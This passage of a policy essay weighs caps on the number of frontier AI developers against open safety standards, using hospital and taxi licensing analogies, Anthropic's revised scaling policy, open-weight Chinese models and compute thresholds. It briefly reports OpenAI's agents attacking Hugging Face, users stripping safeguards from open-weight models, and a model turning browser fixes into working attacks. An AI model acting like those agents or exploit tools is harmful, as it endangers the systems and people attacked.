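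Reviewers have not settled the argument. Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, counted three studies in which the laws reduced deaths, three in which they increased deaths and five that showed no effect. They estimate a 54 percent chance that the laws' benefits exceed their costs, but still expect a net loss of $302 million a year because the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. Their search for studies stopped in 2010. Courtemanche and Garuccio's newer review, which the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, finds that the laws either had no effect on the quality of operations done only in hospitals or made it worse.

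They found better results for procedures that small clinics can also do, such as joint surgery. They think this is because officials who review an application can spot a clinic with no safe way to get a patient to a hospital in an emergency. If so, the benefit comes from the safety check, not the limit on numbers, and an entry standard would provide it too.

The need test also gives existing hospitals a chance to object. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite figures from Kentucky for 2019 to 2023. Among applications that got a full review, officials denied 57 percent of those that someone opposed and 16 percent of those that nobody did. Opposed applications took 10.2 months on average, compared with 5.4 for unopposed ones. Opponents may choose the weakest applications, so the objections didn't necessarily cause the denials. Still, an AI law that required proof that the country "needs" another developer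 would invite OpenAI and Google to argue against licensing Juniper, the imaginary newcomer.

### What carries over to AI

The worry that safety experts are too scarce to support more AI developers is stronger for companies' own researchers than for outside assessors. Pennsylvania could add 20 heart surgery hospitals with hardly any new surgeons because surgeons can work in more than one place, and 122 of the 225 active between 2000 and 2003 did. Outside assessors could divide their time among AI developers in the same way. A developer's own safety researchers mostly can't, because no company wants its staff working for a competitor. If three developers became six, each might end up with half as many safety researchers.

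A rule that requires experience can also become a cap. Pennsylvania's hospitals did roughly 17,800 bypass operations a year after the repeal, so a minimum of 450 each would limit the state to 39 hospitals, fewer than the 43 the old law had allowed. If an AI standard required each company to employ 200 experienced safety researchers and the country had 1,000, at most five companies could pass.

The death rates are a poor guide to AI because they are averages. An average is the right measure when each failure harms one patient. If one of Pennsylvania's new hospitals had been twice as dangerous as usual, with 5 percent of its patients dying instead of 2.5 percent, it would have had four extra deaths a year at 160 operations. Better results elsewhere could outweigh those deaths, so the repeal could save lives overall even if some of the new programs were poor. With AI, one careless developer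 might cause a catastrophe, so the average matters much less than the safety of the worst company.

Hospitals also don't race to be first. The Wilkes-Barre and Scranton area went from two bypass programs to five after the repeal, and none of them could win the whole market by starting a month before the others. In Gan's model of AI development, the prize for being first causes much of the harm, and neither taxis nor heart surgery has a comparable prize. A finding that new hospitals did little harm is therefore almost no evidence of whether a sixth AI developer would make the other five hurry.

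Regulators of surgery can also learn from their mistakes in time. The dangerous hospital in the example would have eight deaths in its first year where officials expected four, which might be bad luck. After three years it would have 24 where they expected 12, which would be very hard to explain by luck, and the state could close it. New York has published death rates for individual heart surgeons, and those with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practicing, according to MDedge, although the hospitals' market shares didn't change. An AI developer's everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, could be counted the same way. But a developer heading for its first catastrophe could have a spotless record until it happened.

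## Which design would last

New York limited the number of yellow cabs for decades before Uber and Lyft began carrying passengers without medallions. A cap on AI developers could also stay in place after it stopped being useful, or become less effective as companies outside it caught up. A safety standard doesn't limit the number of companies, but officials can rewrite its conditions little by little until it keeps out good companies or lets in careless ones.

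### Pressure on the number

In the earlier example, three licensed developers who split $60 billion a year could afford to spend billions on keeping the number at three. Excluded companies would have as much at stake, because a fourth place would be worth $15 billion a year, the same amount the three incumbents would lose between them. But each excluded company would be campaigning for a place that would probably go to another company.

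Excluded companies would be strongest just after the cap took effect. If a cap of three shut out two of today's five American developers, those two would still have money, engineers and customers. Governors and senators from states with their data centers would probably support them, and allied governments might ask for places too. Five years later, the excluded companies might have closed or moved into other work, leaving few people with a direct interest in adding a fourth place. A cap could therefore collapse in its first few years, but if it survived them, it could last too long because few people would still be pushing to change it.

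### Would officials really revoke a license?

If a cap allows three developers, revoking one license removes a third of them. Under an open standard, any newcomer that passes can replace the company removed. Officials could also give the vacant license under a cap to another company, but the cap would have kept every candidate from training a frontier model. If the cap covered training runs above 10^26 operations and the leaders were using 10^28, the replacement would have to increase the computation in its training runs a hundredfold to catch up, and safety rules might forbid such a large jump.

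This weakens the argument that a valuable license makes a company careful. In the earlier example, Juniper, the imaginary newcomer, refused a shortcut with an expected gain of $9 billion because it carried a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost Juniper its $200 billion license, an expected loss of $20 billion. But if officials revoked the license after only 40 percent of accidents, because they didn't want to lose a third of the industry, the expected loss would fall to $8 billion and Juniper would take the shortcut. To deter Juniper, they would have to revoke the license after more than 45 percent of accidents.

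Under an open standard, Juniper's license might be worth so little that the company would take the shortcut even if it were certain to lose the license. Officials could deter it better with frequent inspections and large fines. If inspectors caught the shortcut half the time, a fine of more than $18 billion would cancel the expected gain without shutting the company down. But the FRONTIER Act would fine a company at most $1 million a day for going without an assessor, and at that rate a fine would take 49 years to reach $18 billion.

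A license holder can also fail without breaking any rules. If a cap allowed three developers and one ran out of money, the government would have to accept two, rescue the company or license a less experienced replacement. Lenders who expected a rescue would have less reason to check how the company spent their money. The failing company might also ask to merge with a competitor, and officials would find it hard to refuse if the alternative was bankruptcy. Under an open standard, other licensed companies could buy its chips and take over its customers, and newcomers could still enter.

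Long contracts make any developer harder to shut down. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part comes to about $41 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe even if a regulator stopped it from training. It could still use the computers to serve customers, but its suppliers and lenders would have reason to oppose a suspension. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, millions of people with pensions invested in it might also have reason to oppose one.

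The article proposes a license that would let officials pause a company's training even if it has *take-or-pay* contracts, which require a buyer to pay for capacity it doesn't use. That would protect the regulator's legal power, but someone would still lose the money. Congress could also require a suspension clause in every new contract, so suppliers would price in the risk from the start. These contracts would be a problem under either design, but a cap might concentrate them in fewer companies. If three companies took over the commitments of five equal ones, each would owe two-thirds more.

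### How a standard drifts

A standard can become stricter through a series of reasonable additions. Suppose compliance costs $30 million a year and rises by 20 percent annually as officials respond to new incidents. After five years it costs about $75 million, which is 25 percent of the budget of a company that still spends $300 million a year and 0.5 percent for one that still spends $15 billion. Large companies might support every addition, some of which might be necessary. For each one, officials could ask whether it would have prevented a real failure and whether the company proposing it would have to change anything.

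Competition can also weaken a standard, as it did one that Anthropic set for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

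Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards alone.

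Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes its promises depend on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or greatly speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
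| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

The promise to delay doesn't apply in a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

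A law could solve this problem among American companies because it would bind all of them. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer. But a government can't make foreign developers follow its national standard. If Chinese companies seemed about to overtake American ones, officials could relax the rules for the same reason Anthropic did. A cap with no safety conditions might survive this pressure better because it lets the three licensed companies develop as fast as they like.

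Anthropic had left its stricter safety levels mostly unwritten, so it could have kept its promise on paper by defining them loosely enough to meet easily. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. A regulator might be more tempted, since redefining a term attracts less attention than repealing a rule. Revisions can also make a policy stricter, as in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a trust that helps govern the company the power to approve its outside reviewers.

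### Outsiders a few months behind

Neither a cap nor a standard binds developers outside the government's reach. The most important of these are the Chinese companies, several of which release *open-weight* models that anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing body, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British government's measurements of how far open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap in both hacking skills and overall capability.

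| Measured by | When | Models and skills | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates depend on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months, while CAISI's overall figures show the American lead growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent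 index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of limits on chip exports and on *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Even a nine-month gap is short compared with the life of a law. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up within the year. They might slow down too if they depend on copying American models, but nobody knows by how much.

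An American cap also changes the worldwide number of developers less than it seems to. Suppose there are five American and eight Chinese developers, each with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Developers counted | Chance of at least one catastrophe before the cap | Chance after an American cap of three |
|---|---|---|
| American only | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| American and Chinese | 23.1% | 19.9% |

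Officials who counted only American companies would think they had cut the risk by more than a third, but the total would have fallen by only about a seventh. The example probably exaggerates the risk from developers with weaker models, though they would reach today's American level within months. A strict American standard would also leave the Chinese share of the risk unchanged.

Revoking a license can't undo the release of an open-weight model either. AISI notes that users can remove the model's safeguards and copy it to private computers that nobody monitors. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught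 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also says that the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models.

### Why a compute threshold ages

Existing AI abilities also get cheaper quickly. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

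Those figures are for using models, but training can become cheaper too. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 percent on a widely used knowledge test had 540 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. By 2024 a model with 3.8 billion did the same, according to Scientific American. Smaller models usually need less computation to train, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold.

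The same threshold can also cover too many companies. Belfield explains that governments meant the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it would affect only a few developers. He thought the largest training runs might reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, 2,000 times that threshold. If the threshold hadn't risen by then, a company using a thousandth of the leaders' computation would still need one of the three places under a cap.

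Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030. If officials had raised the threshold as the leading developers used more computation, anyone could train that model without a license. Raising the threshold makes sense for a cap meant to limit the number of leading developers. A standard meant to control a particular danger might need a lower threshold, or tests of ability that don't depend on computation. A law that used one threshold for both purposes would eventually fail at one of them.

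### Dividing places between the United States and China

An agreement between the two countries could close much of this gap. But if they allowed six developers in all, five American companies and eight Chinese ones would compete for the six places, and any division of the places would favor somebody.

| How the six places are divided | American places | Chinese places | American closures | Chinese closures |
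|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| In proportion to the number of companies | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| To the most capable, if the five American companies rank highest | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. If Gul is right, a fixed list of Chinese developers would remove one of China's main advantages, since a little-known company could no longer take the lead.

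Counting companies is fairly easy because frontier training needs huge data centers and chips from a few suppliers. Belfield describes a check in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with training that nobody reported. But Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in data centers abroad, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed in November. Inspectors would therefore have to check data centers in other countries too.

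The number of companies is also a poor measure of how much they can do. China could merge its eight developers into three that kept all the chips and engineers. If the three answered to one ministry, American negotiators might ask whether they were really separate. The agreement would need to limit computation as well, or each country could put all its resources into the companies it was allowed to keep.

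A shared safety standard would be easier to join, because neither government would have to close a company that hadn't failed a test, but it would be much harder to verify. The check on chips doesn't show what a chip is computing, so each country would have to admit the other's inspectors, as it would under a speed limit. Anthropic recommends that countries agree on standards of evidence, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Without that agreement, both countries could sign the same standard while one of them approved almost every application.

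Joining a common regime might make the safeguards cheaper. Anthropic's recommendations would let developers under a credible common regime stop treating one another as threats to their model weights. If China joined, American companies might need less protection against Chinese spies. But if China cheated, weaker defenses would make the weights easier to steal, so it would be safer to keep the defenses until inspections had worked for several years.

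Belfield would encourage countries to join by letting only those with certified AI regulation import advanced chips. Congress is considering a bill that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. If it passed, American negotiators could not offer those chips in return for an agreement unless Congress changed the law. President Trump has also rejected closer cooperation. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents but said, according to Common Dreams, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

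### Expiry dates, reviews and independent standard-setters

A legislature can make a cap expire after, say, five years unless renewed. Incumbents would then have to defend the number in public, and Juniper's investors would know when the market might open. An expiry date is riskier for a safety standard, because companies that disliked the standard could delay the renewal vote until it lapsed. A law that used both designs could let the cap expire and keep the standard.

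Reviews between those votes could tie the cap to a criterion, such as how many developers the available evaluators can inspect. Incumbents would find it harder to argue for a cap of three, but they could lobby against hiring evaluators instead. Because incumbents gain when officials do nothing, the rules could raise the cap by one automatically unless officials publish a reason not to. Compute thresholds probably need a yearly review, since outsiders can match today's leading models in under a year.

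Independent standard-setters could protect a standard from both incumbents and impatient politicians. Anthropic's rules for choosing its own reviewers are a reasonable starting point. Under them, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their organizations should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. Standard-setters who met these conditions would be as hard to find as independent assessors. Long fixed terms would make them harder to fire, but a legislature that feared losing to China could still abolish the standard-setting body or overrule it.

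State laws offer another protection. If Congress passed Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act, which does not override stricter state laws, and later relaxed the federal standard, New York and California could keep their own laws. Developers would then have to satisfy several regulators, which would be harder for Juniper than for OpenAI.
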